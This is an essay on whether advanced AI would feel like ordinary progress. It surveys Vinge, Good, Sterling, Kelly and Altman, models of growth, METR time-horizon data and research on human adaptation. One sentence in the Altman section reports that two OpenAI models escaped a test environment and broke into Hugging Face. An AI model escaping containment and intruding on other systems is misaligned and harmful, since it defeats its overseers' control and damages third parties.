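# Whether Advanced AI Would Be Absorbed as Ordinary Progress, and Why Unsolved Tasks Become the Mark of Being Human

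## What it would mean for advanced AI to be taken in stride

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive change too fast, or in directions too strange, for people to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who gave the idea its present name, expected a rupture. Others think most people would take such a period in stride, experiencing it as fairly ordinary whatever the size of its actual effects. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the novelist Bruce Sterling, in *The Singularity* (2004), have each argued a version of this view.

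People also tend to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Computer scientists call this the AI effect, and some of them quote Tesler's theorem, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. People then look to the tasks that machines still cannot do for what makes humans distinctive.

### Where the idea of a singularity comes from

The use of "singularity" to describe technological change goes back to an undated conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and his friend John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase,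 and it does not mention thinking machines. In the sentence just before it, von Neumann has a different worry, that people might one day lose interest in science and think about "entirely different things".

In an essay, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers working up from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. At that stage, he expected an "explosive development in science", with major medical advances every month and human scientists perhaps playing a lesser role.

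Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument doesn't settle how long each round of design would take, or whether each gain would be as large as the one before. Good guessed that people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

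Vinge put the two ideas together. By his own account, he first used the term "singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* is his January 1983 column in *Omni*, which compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, he set out the idea in full in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in Vinge (2010).

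Vinge argues that this would make the future unforeseeable by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would put people in roughly the position of animals today, and the models people use to think about the future would stop working. Vinge describes events past that point as "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007).

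In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where the rules change profoundly and prediction gets harder, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. The word is easy to misread because a singularity in mathematics can be a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches such a point. A computer whose speed doubles every eighteen months has a finite speed at every date. To reach infinity in a finite time, the doublings have to keep getting quicker. If one took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, the computer scientist Ed Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to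 behave like that, and Vinge's idea doesn't require it to.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought that von Neumann had been talking about normal technological progress, only a great deal of it. For Vinge, superhuman minds were the essence. Without them, he wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cited Gunther Stent, a biologist whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end of progress, but who allowed that intelligence beyond the human would break his forecast. The unabsorbed riches are therefore products of ordinary progress, the kind people supposedly handle well. Vinge may have had in mind the problem he described in a 2007 talk, where he quoted "Edelson's Law", that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially. He blamed the pace of technology and the failure of merely human minds to keep up with it.

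"Absorbed" in that sense means put to use. It can also mean that people have stopped noticing the technology, and either could easily happen without the other.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who predicts that advanced AI will turn out to be "normal" may be making any of these claims:

1. Feeling: people living through the change will find life ordinary.
2. Effects: the changes will be gradual and manageable.
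3. Classification: what machines do will stop counting as intelligence.

Each can be true while the other two are false.

In the most benign future in Vinge's 1993 essay, people who remained unaltered might be treated well, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Their days could feel ordinary, even though the change around them would have been enormous and out of their control. They would hardly doubt that the machines were intelligent.

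The computer Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the win changed very little in how anybody lived. A *New Yorker* writer that April still compared it to the defeat of chess champion Garry Kasparov and said that the Singularity, "on the surface, at least", was getting closer all the time. The passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, also calls the Singularity "the 'Matrix' moment". Although Watson's effects were small and manageable, its win led people to talk of machines overtaking humankind and to credit the machine with intelligence.

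People could classify advanced AI as ordinary software even if its effects were sudden. In 1993, Vinge gave symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design as examples of software that already spared people low-level drudgery, and few users think of either as a mind. Suppose that software regarded the same way eliminated nearly all the jobs in several professions in a single year. People could still call it mere computation, despite the severe disruption to their lives.

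A change can also spread widely without much notice. Ellyn Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, reported for the polling firm Gallup that nearly all Americans use products with AI features and that 64% do not realise it. According to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), an estimated 99% had used at least one of the surveyed products, which included navigation apps, in the previous week. These figures are weaker evidence about effects, since a product that nearly everyone uses may still change their lives very little.

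The claim about effects is that they would be both gradual and manageable, but either could be true without the other. Vinge's 2005 talk distinguishes a hard takeoff, in which the whole transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which takes years. He noted that people might debate exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended. They could therefore live through a singularity, on his definition, while disagreeing about whether it had started. He was much more hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he did not treat slowness as a guarantee of a good outcome. In his 2010 notes, he reported the view of some enthusiasts that if people themselves became smarter step by step, the singularity might be "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". He commented that a sudden change of this kind would not be especially safe, because humans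 are "naturally bloody-minded".

The word "normal" is also easy to misread. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, use it to make a claim about AI's effects, not to predict how people will feel about it. They felt the need to publish a guide with the heading "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

Vinge expected ideas to spread ever faster as the singularity approached, so that "even the most radical will quickly become commonplace". He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and that by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He thought the notion of a singularity would become commonplace too, but that the event might still come as a great surprise, so people could be used to hearing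 about it and still be unprepared.

### How relabelling could make change feel ordinary

The AI effect is a claim about what counts as AI, but the usual description of it also includes a claim about feeling: people get used to a technology before they stop calling it AI. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), which annotates a 2016 report by a Stanford study panel, describes a repeating sequence: AI research brings a new technology into common use, people become accustomed to it, it stops being considered AI, and a newer technology appears.

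The influence could also run the other way. If people reclassify each task as ordinary software once a machine masters it, their list of tasks that take real intelligence will contain only those machines can't yet do. Machine intelligence will then seem to lie ahead, however far the technology has come. There will be no day when it has plainly arrived, and so none of the shock that such a day might bring. A long run of large advances could then feel like a run of useful new programs.

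That mechanism would lessen only the surprise of meeting another intelligence. A translator who has lost her clients to a program may agree that it is "just statistics" and still be as upset as before.

Moving the goalposts means replacing a test after a machine has passed it, whether or not there is good reason to. It is related to the AI effect, but the AI effect concerns what people call intelligent rather than the tests they set, and a person can do either without the other. People usually use the phrase to accuse someone of bad faith. The definition here leaves that out because there can be a good reason to replace a test, as an example from Good's 1965 paper shows. Good pointed out that a chess program might sometimes beat a grandmaster merely by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which would be "a hollow victory", and he suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before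 each game so that memorised openings would not help. He proposed this before any machine had won in such a way. If he had proposed it afterwards, for the same reason, it would have counted as moving the goalposts.

### What evidence would bear on each claim

Learning whether people find life ordinary means asking them, preferably the same people in the same words over a number of years. Usage figures are a poor substitute. The poll that found nearly all Americans use AI products weekly also found overwhelmingly negative views of the technology, Axios reported. And the people who did not know they were using AI had not really got used to it, since they had never noticed it arrive. A good survey would also ask about surprise and distress separately, because someone can stop being astonished by a machine and still dislike what it does to her work.

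How people received earlier technologies is indirect evidence, and its value depends on how closely those technologies compare to advanced AI. Vinge's 2005 talk considers the printing press, agriculture and fire as precedents for the singularity, then suggests that the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom may be the closest. No record exists of how that change was received at the time.

Employment, wages, output, the pace of research, and the number and severity of accidents show the size and speed of the effects. Vinge's 2007 talk describes what would count as evidence against his prediction of a singularity. It suggests that large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it, demand for more powerful hardware would fall because nobody could exploit it, and basic research that depends on better computers would then stagnate. His 1993 essay gives automation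 replacing "higher and higher level jobs" as a sign that a singularity is coming. Anyone can check for these signs without asking how people feel about them. Manageability is harder to observe than speed. It depends on whether people can still correct a harm or stop a system before the next change arrives, and a decade with little visible harm could reflect either good control or good luck.

Classification needs dated testimony that shows what people said a task would prove before any machine could do it, what they said afterwards, and what reasons they gave for any difference. The testimony must come from the same people, or at least the same community, because standards vary widely between speakers. The Stanford panel put even a pocket calculator on the spectrum of intelligence, and held that it differs from a human brain in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" rather than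 in kind. By that standard, a machine's success never stops counting as intelligent. If a panel member praises a program one year and a sceptic dismisses it the next, they disagree, but neither has changed their mind.

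## The argument that a singularity would feel ordinary from the inside

Sterling, Kelly and Altman reach nearly the same conclusion by considering different stages of a singularity. Sterling describes people living after one, and Kelly describes people in the middle of one. Altman thinks one has already begun and that most people are coping well. An objection to one of them may therefore not apply to the others.

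### Sterling on life afterwards

In his 2002 book *Tomorrow Now*, Sterling accepted that a radical break in the human condition might happen and asked what life would be like afterward. He answered, "The posthuman condition is banal", a line Shaviro (2003) quoted in a review of the book in *Histories of the Future*. On this view, the condition is astounding only by human standards, and posthumans are, by their own standards, "just as bored and frustrated as humans ever were".

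The argument assumes that people judge what is astonishing by what they are used to, and that anyone born after a singularity would be used to it. Both assumptions are plausible. But Sterling also has to assume that posthumans can be bored, which is harder to accept. If they differ from us as much as Vinge supposed, they may have lost the capacity for boredom. In his 2004 talk for the Long Now Foundation, Sterling conceded that nobody can really describe life after a singularity, but he thought a few predictions were safe. People wouldn't feel that they were "post"-anything, most things would seem banal to them, and they would still die. He also expected several singularities on different schedules, and thought the process would be messy.

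Sterling offered the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as precedents. The bomb arrived suddenly and seemed to open a new era, and then it "blended in with other tools and problems". This is the best evidence in the talk, and it supports the view that people noticed the bomb at once and got used to it later, even though it remained just as destructive. Sterling told his audience that he worried about "human cognition becoming industrialized", and he sympathised with people who wanted to give up some technologies altogether, so he wasn't offering banality as a comfort.

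His argument applies much better to people who grow up after the change than to people who are forty when it comes. The older people start with the old standards and would have to lose them. Psychologists have tried to measure how fast people do that.

### Kelly on life in the middle

Kelly first posted *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2006 as a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026 with a note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion".

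Part of Kelly's case is that any exponential drawn on ordinary axes seems to shoot upwards just where the chart stops. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's graph in 1800, Kelly wrote, the singularity would have appeared to be in 1800. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended to the present a Kurzweil chart that ended some thirty years earlier, and the singularity then appeared to be happening now. Philip Winston made the same point with a series of drawings. His first curve goes vertical thirty years ahead, but when he extends it by another ten years, that part of the curve looks flat and a new vertical appears further on. Kelly concluded that the singularity is always near, and therefore "meaningless".

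Kelly thought his most important point was that people can see a shift to a new level of organisation only once they have reached that level. To a neuron, he wrote, the path from a few neurons to an alert mind would look like a slow gathering of neurons, with no disruption. He also told a story about cavemen around a campfire, in which one announces that they are all talking, using words, and the others ask what he means. Kelly thought that language and writing had both developed this way, without people noticing the change at the time. He expected "a change in the rules of the game", but thought life over the next hundred years would seem ordinary as it happened.

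Neurons are a poor model for people here, because people remember how things used to be and keep records, while a neuron can't notice anything. The campfire is a better comparison, but language presumably took many generations to develop, so no caveman could have compared life before and after it. A transition that took ten years would be different, since nearly everyone alive at the end would remember the beginning. Kelly's conclusion depends on the change being slow compared with a human life, which is what he and the believers in a singularity disagree about.

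### Steady growth and growth that speeds itself up

The argument about charts is correct for one kind of curve. Suppose that some measure of technology grows as x = e^(gt), where t is time and g is a constant growth rate. Then s years later

x(t + s) = e^(gs) · x(t).

Moving along an exponential curve only multiplies its values by a constant. If Franklin scales his chart so that the value for 1800 fills the page, and someone today does the same for 2026, they draw the same picture. The doubling time is always (ln 2)/g, where g is the growth rate. At every date, half of the current level has arrived during the latest doubling, so every generation has reason to think it lives at the point where the curve bends upward.

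Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted this but denied that it settled anything. He wrote that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders have trouble seeing past, and not to a point of infinity. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth, but held that it becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". He gave the example of the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world, though the two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic chart.

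Kelly is right that an exponential curve has no special point, but the effects of the growth can have one, however the chart is scaled. A network can double for years without mattering to most people, but the number of people is limited, so at some point it reaches them. People living through that change could notice it.

Kurzweil also called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis was logarithmic and counted back from the present. On such an axis, the present is always at the far end, whatever the data. Kelly's complaint was similar, and he and Kurzweil agreed more than the exchange suggests, because Kurzweil used the chart only to show that change had accelerated, not to find a date.

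Kelly's argument about charts also needs g to stay constant. In Good's intelligence explosion it doesn't, because better machines get better at designing machines. The simplest way to write that down is to let the growth rate be kx, so that it rises in step with x, which gives

dx/dt = kx².

If 1/x falls at a steady rate k and reaches zero at time T, then x = 1/(k(T − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches T. Each time the remaining time halves, x doubles. With 10 years left, the next three doublings take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. After ten doublings, x is about a thousand times as large and three and a half days remain. An exponential that doubles every five years would grow fourfold over the same decade.

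No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail at some point before T. Until then, people inside such a process, unlike Franklin, can work out the date, because at the end of every doubling the time left equals the time that doubling took. Their estimate stays the same as the years pass, whereas Winston's vertical line keeps moving away. On this curve, then, the singularity is not "always near", and different dates do not all look alike.

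Both curves are smooth, so until quite late a person could truthfully say that this month was much like last month. Kelly's claim that people see the transition only in retrospect is about perception, so neither equation supports it. The second curve makes it harder to believe, because the doublings get shorter while human lives stay the same length. Eventually a doubling takes less time than a university degree, and then less than a holiday.

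### What the measured doubling times show

People can check whether growth is steady for at least one measure of AI. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks that took people from about a second to around 30 hours. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using METR's 2026 data, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the current rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

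A doubling every seven months is slightly more than threefold growth a year. Kelly's premise is false on this measure, because a chart drawn in 2022 would look different from one drawn in 2026.

But dx/dt = kx² fits no better. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, six times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If doubling times had shrunk in proportion, seven months would have become about five weeks. Each later doubling would have taken half as long as the one before, and the horizon would have become infinite within about ten weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours. The estimates are rough, and the one for Opus 4.6 has a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the top of that range is finite.

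A change from one steady pace to a faster one fits better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more long tasks, gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* also forecasts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. If so, g rose for a while and will fall back, which does not match the second equation. The shift may have been more gradual than these figures suggest, since Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported doubling times falling from around 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

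The doubling time since 2024 depends on the choice of tasks, and on METR's older set it was 109 days rather than 89. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed-up may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where AI companies can train models most easily because a computer can check the answers.

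Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to forecast what AI will do in an office. It also helps explain why people's working weeks can stay fairly ordinary while the chart rises steeply.

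A deeper difficulty affects Kelly as much as his opponents. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no proper scale, as temperature has degrees, so whether it grows "exponentially" depends on what one chooses to measure. On METR's measure, for example, a machine that could finish tasks of any length as reliably as short ones would have an infinite time horizon without needing infinite intelligence.

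The choice between the two equations depends on whether AI's contribution to AI research makes each round of improvement faster than the last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far at the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

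We still can't tell from a doubled pace which curve we are on. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop in stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. The loop speeds itself up only if the gains survive every stage, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. He thought the new evidence favoured acceleration but that it "could go either way". Even without that acceleration, he expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which would mean a larger g and a steeper curve of the kind Kelly had in mind.

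### Altman on getting used to it

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) argued mainly from everyday experience. After "some initial shock", he wrote, most people were already pretty used to AI. People amazed that it can write a beautiful paragraph or a small computer program soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel or create a whole company. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes", he wrote, meaning the least that anyone expects. He thought that living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He asked readers to consider how it would have sounded in 2020 to predict something close to AGI (a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks) by 2025, and to compare that with what the five years had actually been like.

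The argument holds only if each wonder becomes routine before the next few arrive. Altman gives reasons to doubt that it will. He imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, and robots building the factories that build more robots. In both cases the growth rate would rise, yet he calls this "one smooth curve" of exponential progress. A curve can be smooth even as its doubling time becomes too short for anyone to adjust.

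Altman also treats a claim about how the change would feel as a claim about its effects. "Impressive" describes an experience, but something is manageable only if people can in fact manage it. He concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will go, and trusts that a much richer world will be able to afford new policies. That may be true, but the fact that people have got used to chatbots is not evidence for it.

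The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that people were mostly ignoring AI rather than getting used to it. They were busy, so they took the easiest benefits and told themselves they were used to it so they could get on with their day. He said that he too hadn't found the time to learn what the latest models could do. He argued that the world looked less strange than it should because few people had yet used these systems for much, whether good or bad.

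If Altman is right, the people who use AI most should be the least surprised by it, because their surprise has had the most chance to fade. If Mowshowitz is right instead, the public may be calm only because it hasn't looked at what AI can do, and surprise should return whenever someone encounters a capability they had ignored.

Mowshowitz objected to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argued that people can't adapt to some changes, such as decapitation, losing the resources they need to live, or being pitted against something far more capable than they are. He was also unimpressed by Altman's assurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, since people plausibly did both in 10,000 BCE.

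Sterling's argument has the same gap, because his bored posthumans are the survivors. If half the population had died or lost everything on the way, the rest might still find life banal a generation later, and we could not infer from their boredom what had happened to the others. Even among the living, people with interesting new work are poor judges of how the change felt to those who lost their jobs because of it.

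Altman runs a company that sells AI, so it suits him to describe the singularity as gentle. Mowshowitz read parts of the essay as a plea not to regulate him, and quoted Daniel Faggella, who did not expect a gentle singularity and wrote that "the incentives make it hard to say otherwise". Altman's incentives are a good reason to give little weight to his claim that people are coping, but they don't weaken the argument itself. They also don't apply to Sterling, who had no AI to sell and wanted to slow some technologies down.

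By July 2026 Altman was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, *Fortune*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, objected in *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that the systems Altman sells can't improve themselves. A model stays fixed once trained, and the models learned nothing from breaking into Hugging Face. They are right about the individual model, but Good's argument requires only a machine that helps to design its successor, and a model with fixed weights can do that.

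### What would count against it

Kelly's claim that the transition is "completely imperceptible" from within is very hard to test. He predicted that nobody would notice a singularity, and if people announce that they are in one, as Altman and Elon Musk did in the same month, their perception counts as an illusion under the note Kelly added in 2026. Because his claim fits both outcomes, neither is evidence for it.

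His forecast that life will appear ordinary for a hundred years is a better claim because evidence could prove it wrong. It would fail if, for several years in a row, most people surveyed said that life had broken with the past and that they could no longer plan a career or a child's schooling. A week of alarm after a security breach wouldn't be enough. To test whether people see the transition only in retrospect, somebody would have to define it beforehand, for example as AI doing nearly all AI research without human help, and then ask people about it while it was happening.

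A few people do seem to be noticing from the inside. They follow AI for a living, and its progress still surprises them. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, somewhat above what the old trend implied. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied.

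Kelly could answer that they have noticed only the speed. He wrote in 2006 that things would speed up and that this would "only hide the real change". But then he needs to say what the real change is, in terms that somebody could check during the transition. Otherwise no observation made at that time could count against his claim.

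## How people get used to new conditions

Sterling, Kelly and Altman all rely on the idea that people adapt, meaning that their surprise, pleasure or distress fades as a new condition persists. None of the three measured this, but researchers in other fields have, by studying people who lived through unusual weather, new laws, a road charge, widowhood or unemployment. People adapt to some conditions much faster than to others, and they can remain distressed by a condition that no longer surprises them.

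### Unusual weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how long unusual temperatures keep seeming unusual. They collected the 2.18 billion Twitter posts that carried a location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that contained weather words. When an unusual temperature led people in a county to post more about the weather, the researchers took this as a sign that people there found the temperature remarkable.

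For each county and each week of the year, the team used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a baseline and calculated how far that week's temperature had differed from it in each of the previous 15 years. Some places had warmed considerably since the 1980s while others had cooled, and the change varied with the time of year. The team could therefore compare people who were new to an unusual temperature with people who had experienced it every year for some time.

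In cold weeks, people at first commented more on the weather when temperatures were 3°C below the reference, but the extra comment disappeared once a county had had more than five such years in a row. People seemed to compare the weather with that of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the weather two to four years back. This is a shifting baseline, in which people judge the present against recent experience, so slow change goes unnoticed. Extra comment on unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places.

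The team then checked whether people had also stopped minding, using two standard scales to score the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks made these posts gloomier, and still did after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. Scoring words is a crude way to measure mood, but the mood scores and the count of weather posts covered the same population over the same period, so the contrast between them is hard to dismiss. Here it would have been wrong to infer, as Altman does, that people who are used to something are managing it.

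Moore and colleagues also applied the moving baseline to projections for a century of high emissions. The projected warming was very large relative to 1981–2010, but barely above zero relative to what people would by then be used to. On average, the weather would seem cooler than expected in 26% of years. This result strongly supports Kelly's view that people living through an enormous change may find each year much like the last, but it depends on the climate changing only a little in the time people take to reset their expectations. The team also doubted that people would get used to storms, floods and wildfires as readily as to average temperatures.

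### Approval once a change takes effect

Opinions can shift in much less than five years. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studied how people talk themselves into a more favorable view of something they are stuck with. She picked three changes with known starting dates and surveyed people shortly before and after each.

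One case was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before it began and 50 the following week, and the later group viewed the ban more favourably. The surveys were small and covered different people, so this would be weak evidence on its own.

Before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, 248 smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. About half answered again two days before the ban, and the rest two days after it. Those who answered before the ban gave much the same estimates as they had the first time. Those who answered after it gave lower estimates than they had at first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, so they now remembered the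 banned places as a smaller part of their smoking.

The largest study surveyed the same 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Laurin had registered the design and analysis in advance. Nearly twice as many people became more positive about Trump as became more negative. People who said they had learned nothing new about him also shifted toward a more positive view, as did people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. Both findings count against the explanation that the new situation had simply turned out better than people feared.

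Laurin proposes that people rationalise a situation once it feels real, meaning that it is now part of their lives and they can't get out of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that the response varies with the issue. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's ruling in Roe v. Wade, but its ruling on same-sex marriage changed opinion less. People may also respond in the opposite way and resist a rule that limits their freedom, which is called reactance. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) considers both responses. The three field studies covered days or weeks, so they can't show whether the more favourable view lasted.

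### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a charge for driving into or out of the city centre. The plan was so unpopular beforehand that, in the words of the official who ran the charging office, the local Social Democrats thought it "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide". Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and 53% of voters chose to keep the charge in a referendum that September. It returned permanently in 2007 (Eliasson 2014, *The Stockholm congestion charges*).

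*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the city's congestion charge. Among people who had decided, support was 43% in 2004 and 34% in 2005, just before the trial. It rose to 53% after four months of the charge, then to 65% in 2007, 67% in 2010 and 68% in 2011. The surveys did not all cover the same parts of the region, but support in the city and in the wider county differed by only about three points.

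Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, found little sign that people had changed their minds because they saw the charge working, which was most commentators' explanation. Belief that the charge reduced congestion rose slightly in 2006 and by 2010 had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among the drivers who paid most often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

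People also forgot that they had changed their minds. The share of all respondents, including the undecided, who would vote yes rose by 19 percentage points between 2005 and 2006. But in a 2007 survey about the same period, only 13% said they had become more positive. People underestimated how much they had changed their behaviour, too. Car owners' answers implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5–10%, but private trips had fallen by around 30%.

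This weakens the objection that people, unlike Kelly's neurons, can remember how things used to be. In Stockholm, many people remembered it badly after a single year. Traffic counts and surveys taken at the time showed changes that the people involved had missed. Asking people to look back is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether AI has changed their lives or opinions.

It is hard to say how much of the shift was adaptation, because much else changed. The referendum gave legitimacy to a charge that the mayor had promised, before the 2002 election, not to introduce. The parties that had opposed it came to accept it, and the government earmarked the revenue for a new road. The share of favourable newspaper articles on the subject rose from 3% to 42%. Eliasson thinks the main change was that a moral quarrel about cars became a technical question about traffic and money. He also thinks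 a general dislike of change may have played a part, since people who dislike change would first oppose introducing a charge and later oppose removing it. Living with a charge does not always win people over. Gothenburg introduced its own in January 2013, and voters there rejected it in a consultative referendum.

### Happiness after gains and losses

The best-known claim about adaptation is the hedonic treadmill, the idea that people end up about as happy after a gain or loss as they were before it. In the 1970s the psychologist Philip Brickman argued that people judge their lives against their recent past, so any gain or loss soon becomes the new standard. In 1978 he and two colleagues compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents, and a control group. The winners were only slightly happier than the controls, and the accident victims were less happy, but by less than one might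 expect. An influential 1984 review went further, reporting that winners were no happier than other people and quadriplegics no less happy.

The study can't support that. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on wellbeing, points out that the samples were small, the winnings were modest, and nobody ever replicated the study. Brickman's team also questioned each person only once, so they could not see anyone adapt. If the accident victims had been unusually cheerful beforehand, they might have lost a great deal of happiness and still scored close to the controls.

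Panel studies avoid that problem by asking the same people every year. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used more than 130,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60 in a German panel, collected from 1984 to 2003. Each person rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The team compared each person's ratings across the years before and after six kinds of event: marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child, layoff and unemployment.

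The data did not rule out complete adaptation to five of the six events. Widowhood caused the sharpest immediate fall, most of which had disappeared after two years, though the sample included only 123 widowers and 377 widows.

Unemployment was the exception. Compared with periods when they were outside the labour force, men rated their lives 0.76 points lower in their first year of unemployment and 0.85 points lower in their fifth. After more than five years, the loss was still 0.52 points. For women, the loss was 0.53 points in the first year and 0.49 in the fourth. It looked smaller after that, but too few women in the sample had been unemployed that long to be sure.

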